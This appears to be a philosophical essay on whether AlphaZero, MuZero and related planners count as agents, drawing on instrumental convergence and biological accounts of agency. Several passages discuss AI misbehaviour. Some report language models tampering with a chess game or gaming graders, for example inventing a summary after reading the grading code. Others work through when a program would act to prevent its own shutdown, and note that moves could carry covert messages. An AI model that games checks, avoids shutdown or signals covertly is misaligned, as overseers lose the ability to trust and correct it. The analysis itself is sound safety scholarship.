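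In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg (2019) argue that AlphaZero could not become a general agent, one able to act in many kinds of situation, by improving itself. They are responding to a scenario they attribute to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which agent-like behaviour emerges spontaneously from a powerful search process.

They start from the view that action needs both beliefs and desires. Beliefs are like a map and desires are like destinations, so improving a system's beliefs doesn't give it desires. They define desiring something as being disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. They follow Dennett in attributing beliefs and desires wherever this supports successful predictions, so the definition doesn't require feelings.

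Jebari and Lundborg call a desire productive to the extent that it can direct behaviour in diverse situations. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive. Combined with the belief that salad is nearby, it yields a desire to eat the salad, and elsewhere it yields other desires. AlphaZero's desire is to arrange the pieces on a chessboard into a winning position, and this can only yield desires about the board. If it had the more productive desire to win chess matches, and enough beliefs about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

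The main step in Jebari and Lundborg's argument is that an agent can gain a new desire only from desires it already has, unless something outside the agent intervenes. They reason that someone who thinks it is raining can check by looking out of the window, but no observation can show in that way that a desire is wrong. They add that a derived desire can't be more productive than its source. AlphaZero's desire for a winning position can produce a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but the desire to move the pawn can't produce the desire to win. Similarly, an AI that wanted to make paper clips might come to want to beat AlphaZero at chess if that would help it make them, but AlphaZero could never come to want paper clips.

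Jebari and Lundborg consider the objection that evolution produced general agents from very narrow ones. They reply that natural selection resembles a programmer because it acts from outside the organism. They also discuss a game described by the physicist Max Tegmark, in which a computer controls a character that earns points by saving sheep and can die if it meets a wolf. Tegmark thinks the computer has learned self-preservation. Jebari and Lundborg think it has only learned a sequence of joystick moves that scores well, and that it wouldn't avoid a different predator.

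That last answer is too dismissive for a program like MuZero, which also plays levels it has never seen and so can't be repeating a memorised sequence. But their broader point holds, because a MuZero agent trained on one game shows no tendency to protect itself in another.

### Ngo's reply

In a critical reply, the AI researcher Richard Ngo first objects to the idea that AlphaZero is superintelligent without being general. In the published paper, *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* (2020), Jebari and Lundborg draw on a definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, but quote it as the ability of an agent to achieve "its goals" in a wide range of environments. The original has only "goals". The extra word matters because Legg and Hutter meant success at many different goals, which AlphaZero doesn't have. Ngo points out that under the misquoted definition, a rock would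 be superintelligent if its goal were to behave like a rock.

Ngo is right about the definition, but the argument about desires doesn't depend on it. The 2019 version defines intelligence as the ability to change the world to attain one's goals and reaches the same conclusion. Ngo also agrees that agency and intelligence are separate.

Ngo's objection to the account of desires is more serious. If desires can only come from earlier desires, it is hard to see how an agent could get its first one. Ngo thinks Jebari and Lundborg conflate two processes. An agent can derive a new desire by working out how to satisfy one it already has, but training can also give it a desire by changing the agent itself. An AI that learns the computer game StarCraft begins with random parameters and no desire to win. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters until the AI wants to win, without deriving that desire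 from an earlier one.

Jebari and Lundborg allow desires to come from outside influences such as programmers, so they could answer the regress by counting the training algorithm as another outside influence. But this answer leaves their conclusion with very little content. AI companies routinely train systems on a wide range of tasks, and general agency could emerge during that training without anyone intending it. Their argument doesn't rule this out if training counts as external. If training is instead part of the agent, the agent can gain desires that it didn't derive from old ones, and the main step of the argument fails. Ngo makes much the same point when he says that the distinction depends on an arbitrary choice about where the agent ends.

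The argument has another weakness, which follows from Jebari and Lundborg's own definition of desire. Someone who desires a winning position is disposed to take whatever actions they believe will bring it about. If AlphaZero had beliefs about its opponent's power supply and some way of acting on it, the same desire might lead it to switch the opponent off. The narrowness of its behaviour must therefore come at least partly from what it can represent and do. Jebari and Lundborg could insist that the desire is for a position reached within the rules, but a paper-clip maker could have a similarly restricted desire and still need to act in many different situations.

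Their conclusion about AlphaZero is still correct, because its training never rewards it for anything outside the game, however long it trains. This is specific to AlphaZero's training, so it gives little reason to expect the same of a system trained on many kinds of tasks in a more open environment.

### Is choosing a final goal a fair requirement?

Nobody chose to dislike pain or to get hungry. Dennett suggests that if we met unfamiliar creatures on another planet, we could estimate their goals from what they need to survive and reproduce, provided that natural selection had shaped them. Our own basic goals can be estimated the same way. If an agent must have chosen its most basic goals, then AlphaZero is not an agent, but people may not be either.

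The requirement that an agent choose its final goal from nothing may even be impossible to meet. Someone who decides to devote their life to music presumably has reasons, perhaps that music moves them or that they want to be good at something difficult, and those reasons draw on things they already cared about. If they had no reasons, the decision would look more like a coin toss than agency.

People can nevertheless revise their goals, which AlphaZero can't do. They have many goals, which often conflict, and they can give one up or let it fade because of what they have learned or experienced. A hunger striker, for example, puts a political aim above one of the strongest desires that evolution produced. Upbringing and other people influence these changes, but usually nobody has specified the outcome in advance. A fairer requirement would therefore be that a system can revise its goals in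 ways its makers didn't specify. Dung's account of autonomy includes a similar requirement, without requiring the system to have chosen its goals.

AlphaZero may meet this requirement for its learned subgoals, but not for winning. More search wouldn't help, because AlphaZero compares moves by their expected effect on the result and has no basis for comparing a good result with anything else it might pursue.

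## A fixed list of moves in a world that resets

A person with one overriding aim, such as winning an election, usually ends up wanting money and allies too, because they help. AlphaZero also has one aim and pursues it with far more calculation, yet it never tries to get anything from outside the game, in large part because it can do and observe so little. Having no other final goal doesn't explain the difference, since the politician may also want money only for the sake of the election.

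### The list of moves

AlphaZero chooses its chess moves from a list of 4,672. Silver and colleagues get this number by multiplying the board's 64 squares by 73 ways a piece can move from each. Fifty-six of these are straight-line moves of one to seven squares in eight directions. Eight are knight's jumps, and the other nine turn a pawn into a knight, bishop or rook. The queen sacrifice on e8 is listed as a move from e2, six squares straight ahead. Most of the list is illegal in any given position, and some entries are illegal in every position, such as moving seven squares forward from the far edge of the board. The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and scales up the rest.

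The move list for Go has 362 entries, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The list for shogi has 11,259, partly because players can put captured pieces back on the board. MuZero's list for Atari has 18.

Human players have options that these lists leave out, such as offering a draw or complaining to the arbiter about noise. AlphaZero could resign in its 2017 matches, but resigning wasn't on its list of moves. Its designers set it to resign when its estimated chance of winning fell below 5 per cent. They also turned off pondering, so AlphaZero didn't search during its opponent's turn.

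### What the programs observe and what they keep

In chess, AlphaZero's network receives the last eight positions, the colour it is playing, the number of moves so far and the information about castling and draws described earlier. It receives no information about the clock, the opponent's identity or the computer it runs on. In Atari games, MuZero receives only recent screens and its own recent actions. It chooses an action every fourth frame, and its designers capped test games at 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes, so each game contained at most 27,000 decisions.

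The designers also decided where each game began. An Atari game that always starts the same way would also unfold the same way, so Schrittwieser and colleagues varied the start in two kinds of test. In one, MuZero had to do nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30. In the other, it took over from a position a human expert had reached.

During training, finished games affect later ones. For board games, MuZero stored the latest million games and trained its network on samples from them. A program that aimed to increase its future strength might therefore play a strange game now so that the network could learn from it. Neither AlphaZero nor MuZero is trained to do this, because the value each learns to predict covers only the current game. During a match, the network doesn't change and nothing carries over from one game to the next.

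### What the search leaves out

More thinking time would help AlphaZero win, as the tests in earlier sections showed. But every branch of its search tree leads to another chess position, and those positions don't represent how much thinking time AlphaZero has. People set the time budget, and the search can't compare a larger budget with a smaller one.

AlphaZero also doesn't model the opponent's state of mind. A human player in a lost position may set a trap that a strong opponent would avoid, hoping that this one is tired. AlphaZero predicts both sides' moves with the same network, so its search models the opponent as playing the way it does. Tree search can instead use a model of a particular opponent, as the program that attacked KataGo did.

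AlphaZero's search also can't account for being switched off. If someone unplugs the computer on move 30, the game stops, but the rules AlphaZero searches with include no such event. The search therefore can't assign it a low value or select moves to make it less likely.

### Why neither program seeks resources or protects itself

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain subgoals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, are useful for a very wide range of final goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, conclude that dangerous subgoals like these are likely to emerge whatever goal an AI agent starts with. AlphaZero seems to be a counterexample.

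Inside the game, though, the program fits the thesis quite well. It protects its king and tends to gain material, since both are useful for many different ways of winning. There are three possible explanations for why it does nothing similar outside the game: the available actions, the program's model of the world and the scope of its objective.

The fixed list of moves is enough to explain why these programs don't acquire computing time or keep people out of the server room. No chess move does either, so a wish to do them would make no difference. But a short list isn't a perfect barrier, because moves can also carry information. A typical chess position offers about 30 legal moves, and a choice among 30 can carry nearly five bits, enough to encode a letter of the alphabet. A system that understood people could in principle use its moves to spell out a message to spectators, though this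 would weaken its position. AlphaZero can't do this because it has no information about spectators.

The second candidate is that nothing in AlphaZero's rules or MuZero's learned model represents the machine that runs the program. However, a program may not need to understand that it is a machine in order to seek more computing power.

Suppose the designers add a move that doubles the player's simulations for the rest of the game, and include each player's simulation budget in the network's input. In self-play, the side with more simulations would win more often. The value network would learn to rate a large budget highly, as it does an extra queen, and the search would start choosing the new move. MuZero could learn the same thing without anyone writing a rule for it. Neither program would need a concept of a simulation. If the designers left the budget out of the network's input, AlphaZero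 would have much more trouble learning the move's value.

This example also shows that the third candidate, the narrow objective, doesn't prevent a program from seeking resources, since winning a single game was reason enough to take the extra computing power. A narrow objective does limit how many resources are useful and for how long. For example, computing power that arrives after checkmate can't help AlphaZero win.

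Self-preservation works the same way. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch the program off during the game, that this counts as a loss, and that one special move would prevent it. The position is worth 0.2 to the program if the game continues normally, but only 0.1 if it spends a turn on the special move. Without that move, its expected result is

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.08,

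so it should protect itself. If the risk were 5 per cent, the expected result without protection would be 0.14, and it should carry on playing. If the designers simply discarded interrupted games instead of scoring them as losses, training would give it no reason to protect itself at any level of risk. In none of these cases would it try to survive past the end of the game.

Ngo thinks the argument from instrumental convergence applies only to agents whose final goals are large enough in scale to benefit from power and survival, and which are prepared to pursue those subgoals to extremes. He defines a goal's scale as how far away, and how far into the future, the agent considers the effects of its choices. AlphaZero's goal is small by this definition, since it covers only one board for one game.

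Ngo thinks an agent trained in a small environment may still develop large-scale goals. Humans evolved in fairly limited surroundings, yet some now try to influence events centuries ahead. He suggests this can happen when an agent expresses its goal in concepts that also apply to larger situations. For example, an agent that was always rewarded for collecting resources in a simulation might go on to collect them everywhere. As far as anyone can tell, AlphaZero's concepts apply only to the board, so its goal can't expand in this way.

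If engineers gave AlphaZero a longer list of actions, it would probably learn about the machine during further training. The narrow objective would still work, but it would permit a good deal of trouble during the game.

### Acting, wanting and understanding

Bengio and colleagues distinguish a system's affordances, meaning the actions open to it, from its goal-directedness and its intelligence. A system needs some of all three to be much of an agent, so designers can make it less of one by reducing any of them. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals. It would build theories that explain its data and would answer questions with probabilities.

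AlphaZero has a goal and the ability to pursue it, but very few affordances. Bengio and colleagues list ways to make an agent less dangerous, including giving it narrow knowledge, reducing the scope of its actions and letting it plan only over a short horizon. AlphaZero has narrow knowledge and a small scope of action, but its planning horizon is long because its value estimates predict the final result of the game. Long-range planning seems harmless when the other two limits are this tight, but it's much less clear what would happen if one of them were loose.

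### Language models at the chessboard

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine far too strong for them. The models had access to the computer that ran the game, so they could do more than move pieces.

According to the summary in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, tampered with the game in a substantial share of trials instead of losing. They included OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek's R1. Models not trained to reason this way, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried tampering only after the researchers hinted that normal play wouldn't work.

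Lack of opportunity only partly explains why AlphaZero doesn't tamper. The language models in the study could not have tampered without access to the computer, so the available actions do matter. But some models needed a hint before they tampered and others with the same access did not, so something else must matter too. Language models differ from AlphaZero in at least three other ways.

One difference is that the language models had read about files, programs and chess engines before the experiment began, so they could work out how to cheat without having practised it. AlphaZero would need to come across the option in training, probably many times. The researchers also gave the language models their goal in words. They asked for a win, which leaves open whether a win by tampering counts, whereas the rules that score AlphaZero's games don't need interpreting.

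The models' training also covered many kinds of task, and some of it may have rewarded shortcuts. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) provide better evidence about this in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* than the chess study does, which they describe as a single toy setting. They built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its developers or users didn't intend. In one, the model must complete a set of written tasks, but the file describing one task is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading code, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and invented a summary of an article it had never seen.

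They then compared four pairs of models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the trained model exploited the scoring more often, by 32 to 170 per cent. The increase averaged 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others. Both models in a pair had the same actions available, so the action list can't explain the difference. Greater skill may explain part of it, because some of the models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat before training.

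Letting the models reason longer had a smaller effect. All six models tested exploited the scoring more often at high effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. In AlphaZero, by contrast, a longer search only examines more chess positions. Telling the language models not to exploit the setting, or giving them a way to abandon the task, reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

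The models in the chess study were instructed to win, and they tampered in order to do so. The study shows that a goal about one chess game can lead a system to act outside the game, if it has a way to do so and knows enough to use it. None of this shows a language model seeking resources or trying to survive.

### MuZero compresses video

DeepMind's researchers have applied the same kind of planner to several other closed worlds, beginning with video compression. A video encoder gives each frame a number from 0 to 255 that determines how coarsely to store it. Frames with lower numbers look better but take up more space. The whole video has to fit a target size, so the encoder shouldn't use too much space on a quiet opening if a busy scene comes later.

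Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, trained MuZero to choose these numbers on 20,000 clips lasting three to seven seconds. To combine quality and size in one score, they compared each attempt with the program's running average for the same clip and target size. If both the attempt and the average were within the target, the program earned +1 for better quality than its average and −1 for worse. Otherwise it earned +1 for exceeding the target by less than its average and −1 for exceeding it by more. The standard rises as the program improves, but the program cannot change what the standard measures.

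On 3,062 test clips, MuZero used 4.72 per cent less data than the encoder's usual method for the same quality. A variant with a small extra reward for saving space used 6.28 per cent less. The usual method exceeded the target size in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for MuZero. Google DeepMind (2023) reports a 4 per cent reduction in its work with YouTube, and says the researchers then worked on how the encoder groups frames. Google DeepMind (2022) had earlier anticipated a single algorithm that would learn all of an encoder's decisions.

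Because encoding has to be quick, Mandhane and colleagues used MuZero's tree search only in training, with 200 simulations per decision. When compressing the test clips, MuZero took whichever number the policy network rated most highly. The results still look planned. In one clip, the scene changes near the end, and the usual method had almost none of its budget left for the last frames, while MuZero had saved some during the first 140 frames. MuZero had information about the change in advance because the encoder gathers statistics on the whole video before the choices begin.

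Compression therefore increases the program's efficacy, because its choices alter files that people watch and nobody has to approve each one. But the program in use no longer searches ahead, and relies only on what the network learned from search. Its autonomy stays about the same, since it runs only when someone gives it a video and a target size.

Mandhane and colleagues also found that training the model to predict other measurements of the encoding, in addition to MuZero's usual rewards, values and moves, was crucial for planning. For a practical task like this one, those three predictions alone may not be enough to learn a good model.

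### AlphaTensor and AlphaProof

AlphaTensor, which builds on AlphaZero, looks for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). The method taught in school needs eight multiplications of single numbers to multiply two 2×2 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Applying his method twice multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 7² = 49 multiplications.

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for faster methods into a single-player game. It starts from a three-dimensional block of numbers that represents the matrix multiplication. Each move subtracts a simpler block, which corresponds to one multiplication in the finished method. When only zeros remain, the moves together give a correct method. The player loses one point per move, so methods with fewer multiplications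 score higher. A player who reaches the move limit before every number is zero loses further points.

AlphaTensor found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1. In ordinary arithmetic, it cut the number of multiplications used to multiply a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76.

Most versions of AlphaTensor's game offer more than a trillion possible moves at each step, so the search considers only a sample that the network proposes. But every move just subtracts a block of numbers, so AlphaTensor has no more opportunity than AlphaZero to gain computing power or avoid being switched off. How closed a world is depends much more on what the actions can affect than on how many there are.

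One AlphaTensor network handled all the matrix sizes up to five, and training on some sizes helped with others, whereas AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game. This is a small gain in generality, a property that only some agency profiles include. Fawzi and colleagues also changed the reward to favour methods that run quickly on particular chips. The score then depended partly on a physical machine, though AlphaTensor could still act on the machine only by proposing methods.

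AlphaProof applies the approach to mathematical proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an agent inspired by AlphaZero that works in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest problem that year.

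For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates many variations on the problem and trains on them before returning to the original. It therefore comes closer than AlphaZero to a person who improves at a problem by working on it. This is a real change in the learning part of autonomy, but people still choose the problem, Lean still determines what counts as a proof, and a failed attempt only uses up computing time. The results of AlphaTensor and AlphaProof can matter a great deal outside their closed worlds once people use them.

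### Silver and Sutton's proposal

David Silver, lead author on the AlphaZero papers, wants to take reinforcement learning out of closed worlds. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, argue that AI systems can't go far beyond human knowledge by learning from human data, and should learn mostly from what happens when they act.

The agents they describe would live in one continuing stream of experience, perhaps for years, instead of in separate episodes. They would act and observe through many channels besides conversation, and their rewards would come from measurable effects in the world. A health agent, for example, would follow a person's sleep, activity and diet over many months and adjust its advice based on what works. The user would state a goal such as getting fitter, and the system would translate it into measurements such as resting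 heart rate.

All three explanations for AlphaZero's restraint would be weaker for such an agent. Its actions would affect people and computers. It would have reason to learn about anything that affected its measurements, including its own access to them. Its objective would extend over months, so if it were switched off in the first week, it would lose nearly all the reward it could expect. It would not necessarily resist, since its designers could decide how to treat an interruption, as in the chess example. But they would have to make that decision deliberately, while AlphaZero's designers never had to think about it.

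Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people would have fewer chances to intervene in what these agents do. But they expect that an agent that keeps learning could notice when people are unhappy with its behaviour and change it, and that people could gradually correct a badly chosen reward. They also point out that real-world experience takes time, which limits how fast such an agent can improve.

The first of these benefits depends on the reward already giving weight to people's unhappiness. The second is more convincing, but it relies on people noticing the mistake before it does much damage. If AlphaZero's designers had scored draws wrongly, they could have seen the odd results after a few hours and started again from random parameters. Someone whose health agent has spent six months improving the wrong measurement can correct the reward but can't recover the lost time.

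## Agency without self-maintenance

If the computer running AlphaZero breaks down, a person has to fix it. Some biologists and philosophers think this matters more for agency than anything AlphaZero does on the board. In their view, an agent maintains itself through its own activity, and its goals come from its need to do so.

The biological view differs from Dennett's approach, which depends on whether goals help us predict behaviour. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), distinguishes such behavioural approaches from architectural ones, which require the right kind of internal organisation. The biological view is architectural, so AlphaZero couldn't satisfy it by playing better chess.

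### Three conditions for agency

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde start from the everyday idea that an agent does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment, and turn this idea into three conditions for agency.

The first is individuality, meaning that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A cell does this by producing the membrane that separates it from the water outside. A table, a pen and a lamp form a "workplace" only because an observer groups them together.

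The second requirement is interactional asymmetry. An agent must be an active source of what happens between it and its environment, though it need not supply the energy. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with small movements of its wings. An agent also need not be in control all the time. A diver falls just as someone who slips off a cliff does, but the diver caused the fall by jumping.

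The third condition, normativity, is that the interaction can go well or badly by a standard that comes from the system itself. A planet doesn't meet this condition, because it can't fail to obey the law of gravity. Parkinson's tremors start in a person's own body, but the person's goals and norms don't govern them, so they aren't actions.

An agent has to meet all three conditions at once. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten is an individual and the warmth is good for it, but the mother does the warming, so Barandiaran and colleagues don't count the warming as the kitten's action.

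In their full definition, an agent is a network of processes that each depend on at least one other and make at least one other possible. Any of them would run down if cut off from the rest. The network also adjusts its interactions with the environment in ways that help keep some of these processes going. The norms come from the network's dependence on these processes, so food is good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever an observer thinks.

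Moreno and Mossio, in *Biological Autonomy*, similarly describe organisms as systems that produce and maintain themselves and establish their own goals. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, use enzymes to explain the circular part of this theory. An enzyme changes the speed of a chemical reaction without being altered by it. The reactions that enzymes control also produce new enzymes, so a cell can keep replacing them as long as it has food.

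Jaeger and colleagues conclude that only organisms are true agents. They trace motivation to fragility and mortality, and hold that a system has no reason to act if it can't perish or be damaged. Barandiaran and colleagues think being alive is enough for agency but leave open the possibility that something non-living could also qualify.

### Does AlphaZero meet the conditions?

AlphaZero fails the individuality condition because engineers decide what belongs to it. The name referred to a program on a single machine in the 2017 match against Stockfish, but to a process spread over thousands of chips during training. None of its parts produces the others as a cell's parts do. The search doesn't repair the chips, and the network's parameters don't generate electricity. A copy of the parameters can sit unchanged on a disk for years, disconnected from everything else.

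AlphaZero does better on interactional asymmetry, because it selects its own moves and they change the course of the game. Its reliance on mains electricity doesn't disqualify it, since Barandiaran and colleagues count a gliding bird as an agent even though the wind supplies the energy. But their full definition also requires a system's activity to help maintain the system, and AlphaZero's chess moves don't help maintain AlphaZero.

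AlphaZero fails most clearly on normativity, because losing a match game leaves it in exactly the same condition as winning one. Barandiaran and colleagues say that researchers shouldn't treat a system as a model of agency if it only optimises a function that someone else has fixed, which is a fair description of AlphaZero.

Losing can have consequences during training. In AlphaGo Zero's training, new networks had to pass a test that looks a little like survival of the fittest. But the designers chose the rule and could have reversed it to keep the losers, which were just as intact as the winners. A bacterium that starves will die, whatever anyone decides to count as success.

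Farnsworth (2018), in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, separates two requirements that the biological view usually combines. An autonomous agent must have the circular organisation of a cell and embody an objective function that gives it a goal. Farnsworth thinks only organisms have shown both so far. AlphaZero arguably embodies an objective function, since its value estimates guide every search, but it has nothing like a cell's circular organisation.

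### What a bacterium can do

A bacterium such as *E. coli* meets all three of Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions. It swims towards sugar by adjusting the rotation of its flagella, the whip-like threads that propel it, as the sugar concentration changes. The sugar then feeds the chemistry that rebuilds the cell, including its flagella. Moreno and Etxeberria (2005) describe self-construction and activity in the environment as two aspects of the same organisation in the simplest organisms. AlphaZero chooses moves, but keeping its computer running is a separate job that people do.

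The bacterium does almost no planning. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that it senses only a signal that gets stronger or weaker, and has no information about its own movement through space. Jaeger and colleagues call its responses evolved habits, with few alternatives and very little flexibility. They still credit it with basic anticipation, because it behaves as though more sugar lies ahead, which isn't always true outside the laboratory. Dung wouldn't count this as planning, since evolution hard-wired the response and the bacterium didn't learn it.

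AlphaZero can give up its queen because it has found a checkmate two moves later. A bacterium would tend to turn back from water with less sugar, even if there were more sugar beyond it, because it would sense the concentration falling.

A system can therefore maintain itself with hardly any planning, and AlphaZero plans very well without maintaining itself. Both sides can accept this, but they disagree about which ability makes something an agent.

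One clear advantage of the biological view is that it explains how a system can have a goal that nobody gave it. This would answer Ngo's question about an agent's first desire, since a bacterium's need to maintain itself doesn't depend on an earlier desire or a designer.

The view has more trouble with goals that conflict with survival. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, explains most self-sacrifice by its benefits to offspring, relatives or other members of the species, and treats human suicide as an exception. This doesn't seem to cover someone who ruins their health to finish a novel. Barandiaran and colleagues handle such cases better by allowing norms to come from other things that sustain themselves, such as habits or a social way of life. But the more such sources they allow, the less agency depends on staying alive, and the harder it is to say in advance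 which systems qualify.

### Must an agent be alive?

Dung thinks an account of agency should not depend on whether evolution or an engineer produced the system, and should allow for agents made from different materials. Otherwise, an AI system that behaved and functioned exactly like a human would not be an agent, which he finds implausible. He accepts that research might eventually show that only biological systems can be agents, but doesn't want the definition to settle this beforehand.

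This objection has little force against Barandiaran and colleagues, who define agency without reference to evolution or carbon. The processes that sustain one another could be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or social habits. A silicon system could qualify if its parts sustained one another in the right way.

Jaeger also says that living things differ from other things in how they are organised, since they contain the same chemical elements as everything else. But he thinks no program on an ordinary digital computer could have the right organisation. Engineers design computers so that the same hardware can run any software. In a cell, the equivalents of hardware and software depend on each other, because the machinery that reads the genes is partly a product of those genes. His position therefore allows for agents made of other materials, but it rules out every current AI system.

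Dung could still object that agency does not require self-maintenance. Imagine a complete simulation of a person's brain, running on a computer that technicians maintain. If the simulated person argued, changed their mind and made plans for next year, it would be strange to deny that they were an agent just because someone else maintained the computer. Barandiaran and colleagues might reply that the person's habits and projects sustain one another. They could then call the simulation an agent, but only by relying on a kind of self-maintenance that does not involve maintaining the hardware.

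### Organisms that depend on others

It may seem unfair to count AlphaZero's dependence on engineers against its agency, since no organism stays alive without outside help. Kittens need milk, tapeworms need a host, and most people in cities would struggle to feed themselves if deliveries stopped.

Barandiaran and colleagues expect agents to depend on their surroundings, and say that an agent's development may rely heavily on a community of other agents. Their requirement concerns what the system does with the help it gets. A kitten can't obtain its own milk, but it digests the milk and uses it to grow. AlphaZero uses electricity to run its calculations, but not to make new chips for itself.

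This answer works for kittens and tapeworms, but it makes self-maintenance look like a matter of degree. A patient on a ventilator needs a machine to breathe, and someone with a pacemaker relies on a part that their body didn't make and can't repair. They are still agents because their bodies do nearly everything else. But if machines took over more and more of the body's work while the person went on thinking and choosing as before, it is hard to believe that the person would at some point stop being an agent.

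### Adding a battery and a repair routine

Suppose engineers put AlphaZero into a robot that recharges its own battery and replaces its own faulty chips. The network and the selection rule would stay the same, and AlphaZero would choose the same move in any given position. If the robot is an agent and the original program isn't, the difference is not due to how well they plan.

Defenders of the biological view can reply that the robot isn't an agent either. Jaeger argues that putting software into a robot doesn't remove the separation between software and hardware. Barandiaran and colleagues add that a part that regulates the system by a fixed norm, regardless of the state of the whole, acts on it as an external constraint. A routine that recharges the battery at 20 per cent because an engineer set that threshold would be an example. Defenders of the biological view can therefore agree that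 the additions don't improve AlphaZero's planning, since they don't think the additions make it an agent.

The case for AlphaZero's agency would be harder to dismiss if it played for prize money that paid for its electricity and spare parts, and shut down for good when the money ran out. Its wins and losses would then affect whether it could keep running. Barandiaran and colleagues want this kind of feedback between what an agent does and whether it can continue, but they would probably object that the program buys its parts instead of producing them.

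If agency requires self-maintenance, whether a queen sacrifice by AlphaZero counts as a real action depends partly on whether AlphaZero secures its own electricity, even though it would calculate the move in the same way in either case. That is a strange result if the word "agent" is meant to describe how a system makes choices, but it makes more sense if the word is meant to indicate whether the system has anything to lose.

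### Agency and frames of reference

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that deciding whether a system is an agent requires first making several choices. It starts with the conditions from Barandiaran and colleagues, but counts having a goal and adapting behaviour to it as separate conditions, making four in total.

We must first choose where the system ends. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick in a person's hand, which could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, we could draw a learning program's boundary around its whole neural network or around only the last few layers. We must also choose which causes to consider, because the same system can appear to be the source of its actions in one causal model and not in another.

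The third choice concerns goals. We can describe a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees as having the goal of 20 degrees, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. Any behaviour is consistent with a reward function that gives zero for everything. We therefore need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, such as Dennett's idea that they should be useful for prediction.

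Finally, whether a system adapts depends on how adapting is defined. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues call a set of these four choices a reference frame, a term from physics. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and physicists can convert exactly between the two. Abel and colleagues have no comparable theory for agency. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave the mathematical definition and proof for later work.

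Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, a stronger claim than their examples support. Several ways of drawing a boundary may be reasonable, but some can still suit a given purpose better than others. They suggest this themselves when they propose that researchers might choose between frames by how well each predicts or explains behaviour.

Barandiaran and colleagues would dispute the first step of this argument. If an agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another observer, and so on. They avoid this regress by saying that organisms draw their own boundaries. This is fairly convincing for a bacterium, which has a membrane, though they admit that what counts as a system modulating its interaction with the environment often depends on the modeller. AlphaZero has no such natural boundary, so the argument from Abel and colleagues applies to it much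 more strongly.

### Three ways to draw AlphaZero's boundary

"AlphaZero" could refer to the trained network, the network and the search, or the network, the search and the training process. The four rows of the table show how the answers change.

| | Network alone | Network and search | Network, search and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it choose the moves? | Only if someone plays its top choice directly | Yes | Yes, for both players |
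| Which goal describes it best? | Predicting results and the search's choices | Winning the game | Becoming stronger |
| Does it adapt? | Its output depends on the position, but the rule is fixed | Its choice can change during a search, but it learns nothing from one game to the next | Earlier games change how it plays later ones |
| Does it maintain itself? | No | No | No |

In normal play, the search chooses the move. If someone removes the search and always plays the move the network ranks highest, the network chooses instead, though the network itself hasn't changed. It also becomes more useful to describe the network's goal as winning, even though it plays much worse than the full program.

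Most people use "AlphaZero" to mean the network and search together, which is the system that played Stockfish. It adapts in that a simulation may reveal a strong reply and change its choice of move, but it can still lose to the same trick twice, as KataGo can.

If we count the training process as part of the system, the system includes both players. Every win for one is a loss for the other, so it no longer makes sense to describe the whole system as trying to win. "Becoming stronger" is a better description, even though the loss function has no term for playing strength. The larger system also learns from its defeats, so it has more of the learning that Dung counts towards autonomy. The verdict on autonomy thus depends on what we include in the system, much as Ngo said about the origin of an agent's desires.

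The training process also comes closest to the circular organisation of a cell, because the network is trained on games that it plays itself. Some of its preferences even sustain themselves, such as the neglect of a move that the search never tries. But the process doesn't produce its own chips or power. Nothing in it acts to stop the engineers from ending it, and the network doesn't decay when they do.

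We would get a "yes" in the last row only if we extended the system's boundary to include the engineers who replace the chips and the company that pays for the electricity. That larger system would maintain itself and choose its own goals, but mainly because it would contain people. Soto similarly concludes in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* that any agency machines seem to show is really that of the humans who made them. This seems right about AlphaZero's upkeep and objective, but it is less convincing about the individual moves, many of which its makers could not have found themselves.

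## Does searching ahead count as acting for reasons?

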